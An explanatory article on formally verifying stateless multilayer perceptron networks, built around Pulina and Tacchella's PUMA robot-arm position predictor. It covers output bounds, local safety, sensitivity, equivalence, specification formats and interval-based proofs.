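# Safety verification of multilayer perceptron controllers: stateless networks and the PUMA robot arm

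## The robot arm, the network and the absence of internal state

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple kind of artificial neural network that passes numbers through layers of weighted sums to produce a prediction or a command. Engineers who put one in a machine need to know that its output will stay within acceptable limits. Testing a sample of inputs gives some evidence of this, while safety verification aims to prove it for every permitted input.

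Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, presented what were, to their knowledge, the first formal proofs of this kind. Their test case was a small network that predicts the hand position of a PUMA, an industrial robot arm, from the angles of its six joints. They call the network a controller, but the term is loose because the network only predicts a position and issues no commands.

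### The PUMA arm

PUMA stands for Programmable Universal Machine for Assembly. Its designer, Victor Scheinman, had worked on computer-controlled arms at Stanford and MIT, and in 1973 he founded a company called Vicarm to sell them. The robot manufacturer Unimation acquired Vicarm in January 1977 (Scheinman, *Resume*, 1977) and developed the design further with support from General Motors. The arm was first used in a factory in 1978, at a General Motors division called Rochester Products, according to *GM Donates Pioneer Robot to Smithsonian* in the trade magazine Assembly. Unlike its hydraulic predecessors, the PUMA was electric. It ran under computer control and had its own programming language.

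The arm has six joints, all of which rotate. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Planar Kinematics*, an arm needs at least six independent movements to place its hand at any point in any orientation. Pulina and Tacchella chose the mid-sized 500 series, which reaches 878 mm from its central axis to the centre of the wrist.

Laboratories also used the arm. In *The Explicit Dynamic Model and Inertial Parameters of the PUMA 560 Arm*, Armstrong, Khatib and Burdick (1986) describe taking one apart at Stanford, weighing the links, balancing them on a knife edge to find their centres of gravity, and hanging them from two wires to measure their rotational inertia. By 1995 enough of these measurements had been published for Corke and Armstrong-Helouvry to convert them to common units and compare them in *A Meta-Study of PUMA-560 Dynamics*. Teaching exercises such as Virtual Labs' *Forward Kinematics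 of PUMA 560* still use the arm. This familiarity is useful for a verification experiment because simulators of the arm exist and finding the right answer for any set of joint angles takes very little computation.

### Forward kinematics

The correct answer comes from forward kinematics, which maps an arm's joint angles to the position of its end-effector, the hand or tool at the end of the arm. The definition in Lynch and Park's *Forward Kinematics* (2024) also includes the end-effector's orientation. The PUMA network predicts only one coordinate of the position.

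An arm with two joints that moves in a flat plane is enough to show how the calculation works. Let the upper link have length l₁ and the lower link length l₂. Let θ₁ be the angle between the upper link and the horizontal axis, and θ₂ the further bend at the elbow. Fakhari (2024), in *An Introductory Example*, gives the position of the hand as

x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

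Suppose the links measure 0.4 m and 0.3 m, with θ₁ = 30° and θ₂ = 60°. The 0.3 m link then points straight up, since 30° + 60° = 90°, and adds nothing to x. So x = 0.4 × 0.866 = 0.346 m, and y = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5 m.

Each pair of angles gives exactly one position, so the forward problem, going from angles to position, is a natural one for a network to learn. The inverse problem, going from position to angles, can have several answers or none. For example, angles of about 80.6° and −60° also put the hand at the same point, with the elbow bent the other way.

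This task doesn't require a neural network, because the formula for six joints, though longer than the one for two, is just as exact. Pulina and Tacchella point out that MLPs are useful where the target function is unknown. They chose a known function so that they could check the network's output against the correct values.

The formula never gives an x above 0.7 m for these two links, because a cosine never exceeds 1. A network trained only on examples of arm positions has no such limit built in, so it may predict a position that the arm cannot reach.

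### The network

The MLPs in question have three layers. An input layer passes on the n input numbers x₁, …, xₙ, which for the PUMA are six angles in radians. Each of the m neurons in the hidden layer forms a weighted sum of all the inputs and adds a constant, its bias:

yⱼ = aⱼ₁x₁ + aⱼ₂x₂ + … + aⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ

Here aⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from input i to hidden neuron j. The neuron then passes yⱼ through an activation function, in this case the logistic function

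σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

which is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and crosses 0.5 at r = 0. The output neuron takes a weighted sum of the results and adds its own bias d:

ν(x) = c₁σ(y₁) + c₂σ(y₂) + … + cₘσ(yₘ) + d

The output neuron does not apply an S-curve, so the prediction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. This is usual for networks that predict a quantity, such as a distance in metres, rather than a category.

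In a made-up example, a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, and two hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias 0, so y₁ = 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and σ(y₁) = 0.5. The second has weights 1 and 1 and bias 0.5, so y₂ = 2 and σ(y₂) ≈ 0.881. With output weights 0.6 and −0.4 and output bias 0.1, the network returns 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.881 + 0.1, or about 0.048.

Such a network stores everything it has learned in its weights and biases, which number nm + 2m + 1 for n inputs and m hidden neurons. The PUMA network has six inputs and three hidden neurons, so it has 25 weights and biases. That is very few by modern standards, but it is already hard to tell from them how large the output can get.

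The Universal Approximation Theorem guarantees that networks of this shape can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, given enough hidden neurons and the right weights. It does not guarantee that training will find those weights.

### Training, and what an average error leaves open

Training uses a set of example input vectors p₁, …, pₖ and the correct output f(pᵢ) for each. The standard algorithm, back-propagation, alternates two steps. The forward step runs the examples through the network and measures the total error. The backward step adjusts every weight and bias to reduce that error. One round of both steps is an epoch. Training stops when the error settles at an acceptable level or when it reaches the maximum number of epochs.

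A small error on the training examples proves little, because a network can fit its examples closely and go astray between them, a failure known as overfitting. What matters is the error on examples that the network has not seen. Pulina and Tacchella estimate it by leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove one example, train a network on the rest, and record how far that network misses on the example they removed. After doing this for each of the k examples in turn, they combine the misses into a root mean squared error:

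ε̂ = √( (1/k) · Σᵢ ( f(pᵢ) − ν⁽ⁱ⁾(pᵢ) )² )

where ν⁽ⁱ⁾ is the network that trained without example i.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is a reasonable way to compare network designs, but a poor way to establish safety. Averaging hides rare large errors, even though squaring gives them extra weight. If 99 predictions out of 100 miss by 1 cm and the last misses by 20 cm, the root mean squared error is about 2.2 cm. The estimate also uses only k points in a continuous space and gives no information about the inputs between them. The deployed network, which is trained on all the data, is never tested itself, because the estimate comes from k other networks that were each trained on slightly less. Pulina and Tacchella say the PUMA network's estimated error of 0.024 m would count as very satisfactory in practice, yet for some inputs its prediction landed well outside the intended region.

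More testing provides only limited assurance. A grid with 100 settings for each of six joints has 10¹² points. Testing them all at a million evaluations a second would take more than eleven days, and the inputs between grid points would remain untested. Random sampling takes less computation, but it only bounds the probability of failure. If 10,000 randomly drawn inputs all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of inputs fail. Assuming that the inputs in service resemble the random ones, a machine that consults the network 100 times a second could still receive a bad output roughly every half minute, which is too often for a robot arm working near people.

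Guaranteed bounds on network outputs existed before 2010. In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent filed in 1999 with aircraft fuel gauging in mind, Zakrzewski evaluates a network on a grid and uses a limit on the function's steepness to bound its value everywhere between the grid points. In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) obtained guaranteed bounds by computing with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Pulina and Tacchella's claim to be first should therefore be read narrowly. They introduced automated logical reasoning, which relies on a type of program called an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories").

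An SMT solver takes a logical combination of constraints, such as "x ≥ y, and y ≤ 0, and either y > 0 or x > 0", and either finds values that satisfy it (such as x = 1 and y = 0) or proves that there are none. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) explain in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* that the solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable, searches for an assignment that makes the whole formula true, and passes the resulting inequalities to an arithmetic procedure that checks whether any real numbers satisfy them all. An engineer can describe a network to the solver and ask for an input that pushes the output past its limit. If the solver finds that no such input exists, it has proved that the network, as described, always stays within the limit.

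### Stateless, exactly

Reasoning about all inputs at once only works if the network is stateless, meaning that it computes one fixed function. There must be a single function ν, fixed before the network enters service, such that the output at every time t is ν(x(t)), where x(t) is the input at time t. The same input therefore always produces the same output, regardless of earlier inputs.

An MLP with fixed weights is stateless because its equations contain no term for time or earlier inputs. Zakrzewski emphasized this property when arguing that such networks could satisfy the authorities that certify flight software. In his account, neural networks have a reputation for unpredictable behaviour because people confuse training, which can be unpredictable, with the operation of a trained network, which is always deterministic. He considered a trained feedforward network no harder to understand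 than a look-up table, and held that one can verify it without knowing how its weights were obtained.

A stateless network is easier to verify than a system with memory. A system with memory contents s(t) and input x(t) updates its memory by a rule s(t+1) = g(s(t), x(t)) and produces an output q(s(t), x(t)). To show that the output never leaves an interval [l, h], one has to know which memory contents can arise, and that depends on every possible sequence of inputs. A device with ten possible inputs has 10²⁰ different input histories after twenty steps, but if it is stateless, it is enough to check the output for each of the ten inputs.

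A stateless network's output depends only on its current input, so its safety can be checked without reasoning about time. If ν(x) lies in [l, h] for every x in the input domain, the set of inputs over which the property has to hold, then the output stays within [l, h] at every moment of every run. The converse is also true if each of those inputs can really occur. Checking the network's behaviour therefore only requires checking the range of one function. Xiang and Johnson (2018) make the same argument explicitly in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, reasoning that feedforward networks are memoryless and so can be treated as mathematical functions whose range can be estimated.

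The range can still be hard to find. A real-valued input domain contains infinitely many points, so the network cannot be evaluated at every one. Xiang and Johnson consider the exact output set of a typical MLP extremely difficult to compute, so they compute a slightly larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. The remaining difficulty is geometric and arithmetic, because the network's output does not depend on earlier inputs.

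### Borderline cases

Real systems often mix stateless parts with parts that remember, so it is worth checking where the definition draws the line.

An engineer who wants a network to react to motion might supply the last five readings of each joint, which gives it thirty inputs instead of six. The network is still stateless, because it computes a fixed function of those thirty numbers, and the only memory is the buffer that stores the readings. The input domain needs care, because if each reading can vary independently over its full interval, the domain includes sequences in which a joint swings from one end of its travel to the other within a hundredth of a second, which no arm does. A proof over such a domain is valid, and stronger than necessary, but a counterexample may describe a movement that cannot happen. Requiring consecutive readings to differ by at most some fixed amount removes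 the worst of these counterexamples, and SMT solvers handle such constraints easily.

Unlike a multilayer perceptron, a recurrent network feeds some of its neurons' outputs back in at the next step, so identical inputs can produce different outputs depending on what came before. Formal work on such networks goes back at least to *Verifying Properties of Neural Networks* (2001). Treating the carried-over values as extra inputs makes a single step a function again. Values from logistic neurons always lie between 0 and 1, so a bound that holds for every combination of carried values in that range holds after any history, provided that the starting values also lie in the range. But most of those combinations may never arise, so the proof can fail even when the network is safe. A sharper answer requires working out which combinations do arise, and that again means tracking what happened in earlier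 steps.

An ordinary MLP that keeps learning in service has state, even though its layers contain no feedback loops. Each update changes the weights in a way that depends on recent inputs, so the weights themselves act as the state. A proof about the network therefore covers only the weights it had when it was verified. Pulina and Tacchella found cases where retraining with a single additional example left their tool unable to confirm bounds that it had proved before. Treating the weights as extra inputs is less attractive here than it was for the recurrent network, because weights have no natural limits like 0 and 1, so someone would have to cap how far learning can move them. The constraints would also be harder to solve, because they would multiply one unknown by another. Freezing the weights before verification is much simpler, and Zakrzewski restricts his method to pretrained networks.

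Some learned policies (rules for choosing actions) use a network to compute probabilities and then draw an action at random. Such a policy has no memory, but it fails the definition because the same input can lead to different actions. Treating the random draw as another input fixes this. If r is a random number between 0 and 1 and the action is ν(x, r), then a bound over all x and all r holds for every draw. This works only if the draw has limits. A policy that adds noise from a bell curve to its output has no guaranteed bound unless the designer clips the result, since any value is possible with some tiny probability.

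A stateless network may drive an arm that has state, since the arm's position and speed carry over from one moment to the next. In simplified form, Xiang and Johnson's model of such a system is s(t+1) = f(s(t), ν(s(t))), where s is the state of the arm, ν is the network and f describes how the arm responds to the network's command. The closed loop, meaning the network and arm together, therefore has memory even though the network has none. Suppose a network sets the speed of the hand, and a proof shows that the speed never exceeds 0.1 m per second. In ten seconds at that speed, the hand moves a full metre and could hit a wall. The proof is correct, but it covers only the network's output, and any proof about the movement has to include the arm. This problem does not arise for the PUMA network because it does not drive anything.

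### Agents with states to search

Researchers had verified a different type of learning system before 2010. Pulina and Tacchella single out a series of papers by Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory as close to their own work. Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) considers agents whose plans are finite-state automata, which consist of a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. Her running example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover is either collecting or delivering samples, the other is either receiving samples or passing them on, and the lander is transmitting, pausing or receiving, so together they have at most 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states.

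Model checking can verify such a plan. A program visits every reachable state, checks whether the required property holds, and returns either "yes" or a counterexample. The check always ends because there are finitely many states, but the computation grows quickly because the number of joint states is exponential in the number of agents. Gordon's main concern is that the agents adapt their plans in the field through small evolutionary changes, and any change might break a property that held at launch. Her basic answer is to verify again after every adaptation, and most of the paper is about making that fast enough to be useful. She proves that certain kinds of change can never break certain classes of property, so no new check is necessary. For other changes, she gives algorithms that recheck only the affected part of the plan. In her experiments, one of them ran up to half a billion times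 faster than starting over.

Pulina and Tacchella judged these results unsuitable for their purposes because MLPs are stateless and work on continuous variables. Both reasons seem right. A stateless network has no reachable states to search, and its inputs cannot be checked one by one because even a single joint angle takes infinitely many values. Gordon's question of whether the old guarantee survives still applies when a verified network is retrained, although her methods carry over less well. The lost bounds in Pulina and Tacchella's retraining experiments show that the guarantee may not survive. The question is still open in general. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a research programme in which verification runs inside the learning loop.

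## Which safety properties can be stated for a stateless network

A stateless network is a function, so a safety property for it is a statement about which outputs go with which inputs. A single bad input is enough to refute some of these statements, while others compare two inputs or two networks.

### Output bounds

Pulina and Tacchella call an MLP safe when its output stays between two fixed thresholds for every permitted input. Their input domain gives each input its own closed interval,

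I = [u₁, v₁] × … × [uₙ, vₙ]

and the network satisfies the output bound if

for all x in I: l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h

where l and h are the safety thresholds. Take the two-joint arm with links of 0.4 m and 0.3 m, and let both angles range from 0° to 90°. The true horizontal position of the hand then runs from −0.3 m, with the upper link vertical and the lower one pointing backwards, to 0.7 m, with the arm stretched out flat. With l = −0.3 and h = 0.7, the bound means that the network never predicts a position that the arm cannot reach from those angles.

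The definition suits any quantity with a fixed limit. Pulina and Tacchella mention the reach of an industrial arm, the percentage of a component in a mixture, and the dose of a drug.

Networks with several outputs need a more flexible form of safety requirement. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) allow the requirement to be any condition on the output vector, and call the network safe if no output in its reachable set violates it. For example, a network that predicts both coordinates of the hand might have to keep its predictions out of a rectangle where a pillar stands. Separate limits on the two coordinates cannot express this if the pillar is in the middle of the workspace.

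### Preconditions and postconditions

Sometimes the right limit depends on the input. When the elbow of the two-joint arm bends by 90° or more, the hand is at most √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 m from the shoulder, so a prediction of 0.6 m must be wrong even though the arm can reach 0.6 m in other poses. The requirement "if θ₂ is between 90° and 150°, the prediction lies between −0.5 and 0.5" has the general form

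for all x: if pre(x), then post(ν(x))

where pre is a precondition on the input and post a postcondition on the output. Leofante and colleagues call this invariance. The output bound is the special case where the precondition is "x lies in I" and the postcondition is "the output lies in [l, h]". A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition and gives an output that violates the postcondition.

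The form also works when the output is a choice rather than a quantity. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It takes five measurements of another aircraft and returns one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a property requiring that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

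Leofante and colleagues sorted the literature up to 2018 into three kinds of property: invariance, invertibility and equivalence. They also distinguished global properties, which cover the full input domain, from local ones, which cover particular regions of it. Almost all the work they found was about invariance. They classed the 2010 PUMA paper under global invariance and reported that its successor, Pulina and Tacchella (2012), added local invariance and global sensitivity.

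### Local safety

An output bound allows the network to be wrong by almost the full width of the interval. Local safety is stricter, because it ties the output to a known correct answer. Let p be an example whose correct output f(p) is known. The network is locally safe around p, with input radius δ and tolerance ε, if

for all x in I: if |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, then |ν(x) − f(p)| ≤ ε

The tolerance ε must allow for how far the hand itself moves when the joint angles change. If the two-joint arm is at θ₁ = 30° and θ₂ = 60° and each angle may change by 0.05 radians (just under 3°), the hand's true position moves by up to 4 cm, so even the exact formula would fail with ε set to 3 cm. The hand moves less in other poses, so one tolerance does not suit every example. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, similarly expect that acceptable thresholds for local robustness, a related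 property of classifiers, will need to be set point by point.

Definitions of robustness usually compare a network's outputs with one another. Cordeiro and colleagues require inputs close to a chosen point to produce outputs close to the network's output at that point. A network that puts the hand 20 cm too far to the left throughout the neighbourhood meets this requirement but fails local safety. For classifiers, robustness means that the label stays the same. Urban (2025), in the lecture slides *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, calls this local prediction stability and treats stability and safety as separate requirements.

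Local properties leave most of a six-dimensional domain uncovered. The PUMA training set has 141 examples. If each joint ranges over 2 radians and δ is 0.1, the box around one example fills a millionth of the domain, and all 141 boxes fill at most 0.014%. To cover the whole domain, the boxes would have to extend at least 25° either side of each example, even with ideal spacing. Rotating a single joint that far can move the hand of a stretched-out PUMA by more than 30 cm, so the tolerance would have to be too wide for the property to mean much.

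### Sensitivity

Sensitivity drops the known examples and compares every pair of nearby inputs. The network satisfies a sensitivity limit if

for all x and x′ in I: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, then |ν(x) − ν(x′)| ≤ ε

One safety property for a stateless network is that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. For a robot arm, this rules out a prediction that jumps by 10 cm when a joint sensor's reading changes by a tenth of a degree. A counterexample is a pair of inputs that are close together but whose outputs are too far apart.

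A limit of this kind follows from the weights of a logistic MLP by hand. Let Δ be the largest change in any single input. The weighted sum in hidden neuron j changes by

|yⱼ − y′ⱼ| = |Σᵢ aⱼᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)| ≤ Δ · Σᵢ |aⱼᵢ|

because the bias cancels and no input changes by more than Δ. The slope of the logistic function at r is σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is never more than 1/4 and reaches that value at r = 0. So the neuron's output changes by at most a quarter of the change in its weighted sum:

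|σ(yⱼ) − σ(y′ⱼ)| ≤ (1/4) · Δ · Σᵢ |aⱼᵢ|

The output neuron multiplies each of these changes by cⱼ and adds them up, and its own bias cancels too. In the worst case all the changes push the same way, which gives

|ν(x) − ν(x′)| ≤ (1/4) · Σⱼ |cⱼ| · Σᵢ |aⱼᵢ| · Δ

The small network from the first section has hidden weights (2, −1) and (1, 1) and output weights 0.6 and −0.4. The factor in front of Δ is (1/4)(0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 0.65, so a change of 0.1 in each input can change the output by at most 0.065. Moving the inputs from (0.5, 1) to (0.6, 0.9) changes the output by about 0.045.

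The bound is loose because it assumes that every neuron is at the steepest part of its activation curve and that no two neurons have opposing effects on the output. In this network, raising the first input raises the output through one neuron and lowers it through the other. Keeping track of the signs reduces the factor from 0.65 to 0.45. With more neurons, the simple bound usually misses more cancellation and can become too large to be useful.

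Xiang and colleagues define the maximum sensitivity at a point as the smallest ε such that changing the input by at most δ changes the output by at most ε. They reject earlier definitions for safety because those average the change in output over many inputs and weights. Like an average error, that average can be small even when the output changes a lot at some inputs.

The limit must also suit the task. The true position of the two-joint arm's hand can change by up to 1 m per radian when both joints turn together, so a much lower limit over a domain containing the relevant poses rules out every accurate network.

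### Equivalence

Equivalence compares two networks, ν and ν′. In its practical form it requires

for all x in I: |ν(x) − ν′(x)| ≤ ε

Leofante and colleagues define two networks as equivalent if their outputs are exactly equal wherever both outputs satisfy a postcondition. They suggest proving that a small network is equivalent to a large one, so that the small one can replace it and save memory and energy.

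Equivalence also helps with the retraining problem. If ν stays within [l, h] and ν′ never differs from it by more than ε, then ν′ stays within [l − ε, h + ε]. So if [l, h] lies at least ε inside the safe range, an engineer who makes a small change to the weights can keep the safety guarantee by proving that the output changes by at most ε.

For the MLPs in this case, equivalence can be stated as an output bound. Two networks can be combined into a single MLP that computes ν(x) − ν′(x) by placing their hidden neurons side by side, keeping the first network's output weights, reversing the signs of the second's, and subtracting the second output bias from the first. The two networks are equivalent exactly when the combined network's output stays within [−ε, ε]. Sensitivity reduces to a bound in much the same way, using two copies of one network with separate inputs and a precondition that keeps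 those inputs close. Katz and colleagues describe this two-copy construction for checking robustness over all inputs at once. It doubles the size of the problem, so the PUMA network would require a solver to handle twelve inputs and six hidden neurons.

### Invertibility

Invertibility runs from outputs back to inputs. It requires that for every output in some range, at least one permitted input produces it:

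for all y: if post(y), then there is an x with pre(x) and ν(x) = y

This differs slightly from the formula in Leofante and colleagues' paper, which has "y = ν(x)" on the "if" side. Any x that the network does not map to y satisfies their formula as written, so the formula is true of nearly every network. Their explanation makes it clear enough that they mean the useful task of finding an input that produces a given output.

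For a robot arm, the property might be that for each position from −0.3 m to 0.3 m, some permitted set of joint angles makes the network predict that position. With a single output, this is easy to prove. The network is continuous and its input domain has no gaps, so if one input gives −0.3 or less and another gives 0.3 or more, inputs between them give every value in the range. Refuting the property is harder because it requires showing that no permitted input produces some value in the range. Leofante and colleagues suggest using such refutations in debugging, because testing might not reveal that a network can never produce an output that it should.

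### Safety and accuracy

An MLP whose output weights and output bias are all zero returns 0 for every input. It satisfies every output bound with l ≤ 0 ≤ h, and it satisfies the strictest possible sensitivity limit because its output never changes, but it is useless for predicting where a robot's hand is. It would fail invertibility, as well as local safety around any example whose correct output is far enough from 0.

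Specifications for robots have the same weakness. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that must return periodically to its charging station. Unless the robot also has a reason to collect objects, it complies best by staying at the station permanently.

An accurate network can also fail verification. Suppose both joints of the two-joint arm again range from 0° to 90°, and the property requires predictions of at most 0.5 m. With both angles at 0° the hand is at 0.7 m, so a network that is never wrong by more than 1 cm predicts at least 0.69 m. A verifier will correctly report this input as a counterexample, although the network works as trained. The fault is in the property, because its domain includes angles that put the hand beyond its threshold.

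This mismatch is easy to create by accident, because Pulina and Tacchella's input domains are boxes and the set of acceptable poses usually isn't one. If the acceptable region runs from −0.35 m to 0.35 m, the two-joint arm is inside it at (90°, −90°), with the hand at 0.3 m, and at (30°, 90°), with the hand at about 0.2 m. But any box that contains both poses also contains (30°, −30°), where the hand is at about 0.65 m. So a designer who collects training examples only from the acceptable region and draws the smallest box around their joint angles can still get a domain in which the arm itself exceeds the bound.

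A guarantee about the network's largest error would connect its accuracy to its safety. Let e be the largest error anywhere in the domain. If the true position always stays at least e inside the thresholds, the network is safe. If the true position ever goes more than e beyond a threshold, the network is unsafe. Cross-validation does not provide e because it estimates only the average error.

One such property is accuracy, which requires that |ν(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for all x in I. Leofante and colleagues credit Zakrzewski with the first analytical method for verifying a network's accuracy. Stating this property requires a usable description of f. The robot arm has one, but its sines and cosines make the proof harder. Where no formula for f exists, a bound on the output may be the strongest property one can state.

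### The clamping objection

The computer scientist Lindsey Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, found output bounds "kind of boring". She pointed out that a processing step after the network can clamp outputs to the required range. Clamping to the range [l, h] replaces any output below l with l and any output above h with h, which takes one line of code and no proof.

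If a network commands the speed of the robot's hand and the limit is 0.1 m per second, a clamp on the network's output enforces the limit for every input, including inputs outside the verified domain, and continues to do so after retraining. A proof about the network covers only the verified domain and the weights it was proved for. An engineer should probably fit the clamp whether or not a proof exists.

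The proof is still useful because it shows that the clamp will never act on inputs in the domain. When a clamp does act, it replaces the network's command with one that may be poor. For example, if a network recommends ten times the maximum dose of a drug, the clamp reduces it to the maximum dose. That dose is within the limit, but there is little reason to think it is right for a patient whose data produced an absurd recommendation.

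Kuper's argument also applies beyond output bounds. Software can enforce any postcondition it can check at run time, as long as it has an acceptable output to substitute. For example, it could veto "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is straight ahead, though it would then have to choose one of the other four advisories. Local safety requires a connection between the output and the correct answer, which a clamp cannot enforce because the software does not know that answer.

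When a network predicts a position, as the PUMA network does, clamping its output changes the prediction but does not move the arm. Suppose the thresholds are −0.35 m and 0.35 m, the hand is at 0.30 m, and the network predicts 0.60 m. Clamping the prediction to 0.35 m reduces the error from 30 cm to 5 cm, and clamping can never increase the error while the true position is inside the interval. But 0.60 m was recognisably wrong and 0.35 m looks normal, so whatever caused the fault will go unnoticed. Clamping is worse when the hand really is at 0.60 m and the network predicts this correctly, because the clamped value places the hand at the edge of the acceptable region when it is 25 cm beyond it.

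An alarm would be more sensible here than a clamp. Manganaris and colleagues describe run-time monitors, which check a robot's behaviour during operation and can halt it when they detect an error. A monitor on the PUMA network could stop the arm whenever a prediction left the interval, but it would not detect wrong predictions inside the interval.

So clamping is a poor substitute for verification in the PUMA case, but a version of Kuper's complaint still holds. A proof that predictions stay in range is weak evidence that they are right, because the network that always returns 0 also stays in range. Kuper thought local safety looked more promising. In a second post, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), she welcomed a method for verifying robustness in larger networks but regretted that it could examine only the region around one chosen input at a time.

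### Choosing the domain and the thresholds

People have to choose I, l and h, because the mathematics does not determine them. For the PUMA network, Pulina and Tacchella chose a region that they considered safe for the arm's motion and took their training examples from inside it. For ACAS Xu, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote the original properties, of which there were only nine. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) considers it unrealistic to verify correct behaviour in all cases, because no complete formal specification exists. Engineers can instead verify a list of particular requirements, which may be incomplete.

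A proof holds only for the domain and thresholds used in it. If the domain stops at 90° and a joint reaches 95° in service, the proof gives no assurance at that moment. A cautious engineer can choose a large domain and tight thresholds, because a proof over a large domain covers every smaller domain inside it, and a proof of tight thresholds also establishes wider ones. However, these choices make the proof harder and produce more counterexamples that describe no real danger, including poses in which the arm would pass through its own base.

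Before running the network, the software can at least check that each joint angle lies within its interval, and stop the arm if one does not. This check takes about as little computation as a clamp. Without it, or a physical stop that does the same job, the proof's precondition that the angles lie in the domain is only an assumption.

No such check is available for image inputs, because nobody has an exact definition of the images a camera will capture. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual compromise of verifying small regions around the training examples and treating their union as a stand-in for the real inputs. The robot arm is an easier case because its joints have known limits, which six intervals describe, although real movements may use only a small part of the resulting box.

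### How specifications are written now

The standard format for verification queries is VNN-LIB, which is used in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. A query consists of constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and the network itself is stored in a separate file. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the format supports only questions of the form "is there an input such that …?", so the writer must negate the desired property by hand. To check an output bound on the PUMA network, the query would set lower and upper limits for each of the six angles and require an output below l or above h.

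Most such constraints are linear. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) bases its specification language on linear real arithmetic, which combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". An algorithm can always decide whether a formula in this arithmetic is true. Intervals can be written in this language, but a circular region around the base of an arm cannot, because its equation contains squares. The engineer has to replace the circle with a polygon.

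Cordeiro and colleagues find VNN-LIB too limited. A query can refer to only one network, so users must merge two networks into one before checking that they are equivalent. A query also cannot refer to hidden neurons. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics needs a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small image classifier. Neither the format's syntax nor its semantics is formally defined, so it is hard to be certain that a query expresses what its author intended.

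The quantities in an engineer's requirement may differ from the numbers that reach the network. An engineer may think in degrees while the network takes radians, or angles rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A proof over the wrong units can be logically valid without showing that the network meets the requirement. Some inputs have only two meaningful values, such as whether a gripper is open or closed. Verification usually lets such an input take any value from 0 to 1, so the verifier also checks states that the software doesn't have, such as a gripper that is 0.97 closed.

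Newer languages are designed to address this. CAISAR, a platform with its own specification language, can handle several networks in one specification and pass the resulting queries to many verifiers. In the Vehicle language, the user also describes how real-world quantities become network inputs, and the compiler produces the low-level queries. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) presents a version of Vehicle in which the user writes one specification, uses it to train and verify the network, and then exports it to an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks proofs written with human guidance. There it can serve as one step in a proof about a whole system. Using one specification throughout matters because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, researchers have found mismatches between what training optimises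 and what verification checks, even for simple robustness properties.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that when a network acts as a feedback controller, the specification concerns the states of the machine it controls. Manganaris and colleagues survey the temporal logics that robotics researchers use for such specifications. These logics add operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a requirement can take the form "eventually reach region A and always avoid region B". They also report that correct and complete specifications become harder to write as the robot and its surroundings become harder to model. Some researchers try to extract specifications automatically from recordings of a robot's behaviour, but the search is still intractable for the full language of one widely used temporal logic.

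## Proving an output bound with intervals

Pulina and Tacchella prove an output bound by replacing the network with an abstraction, a simpler model that takes an interval for each input and returns an interval for the output. If the output interval always contains every output the network could give for those inputs, then proving that the interval stays between the thresholds proves that the network's output does too.

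The method uses a stand-in for the network because the logistic function contains an exponential. Pulina and Tacchella point out that theories of arithmetic with such functions are in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question in them. Linear inequalities don't have this problem, so the aim is to describe the network with them alone and accept some loss of precision.

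### The crudest bound

One bound needs almost no calculation. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, a hidden neuron with output weight cⱼ contributes something between 0 and cⱼ. Adding up the extremes gives

d + (sum of the negative cⱼ) ≤ ν(x) ≤ d + (sum of the positive cⱼ)

The two-neuron network from the first section has output weights 0.6 and −0.4 and output bias 0.1, so its output lies between −0.3 and 0.7. This bound holds for every input, even one outside the verified domain, such as a joint angle of a million radians reported by a broken sensor.

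The crude bound ignores the hidden weights and the input domain, so it is usually too wide. If the output weights are 50 and −50, the bound is −50 to 50, even if the two neurons' contributions nearly cancel for every input in the domain.

### Computing with intervals

To make use of the domain, we can carry intervals through the network's formula in place of numbers. Adding two intervals adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends:

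[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

k·[a, b] = [ka, kb] if k ≥ 0, and [kb, ka] if k < 0

The logistic function always rises, so it turns [a, b] into [σ(a), σ(b)]. A multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer needs no other operations.

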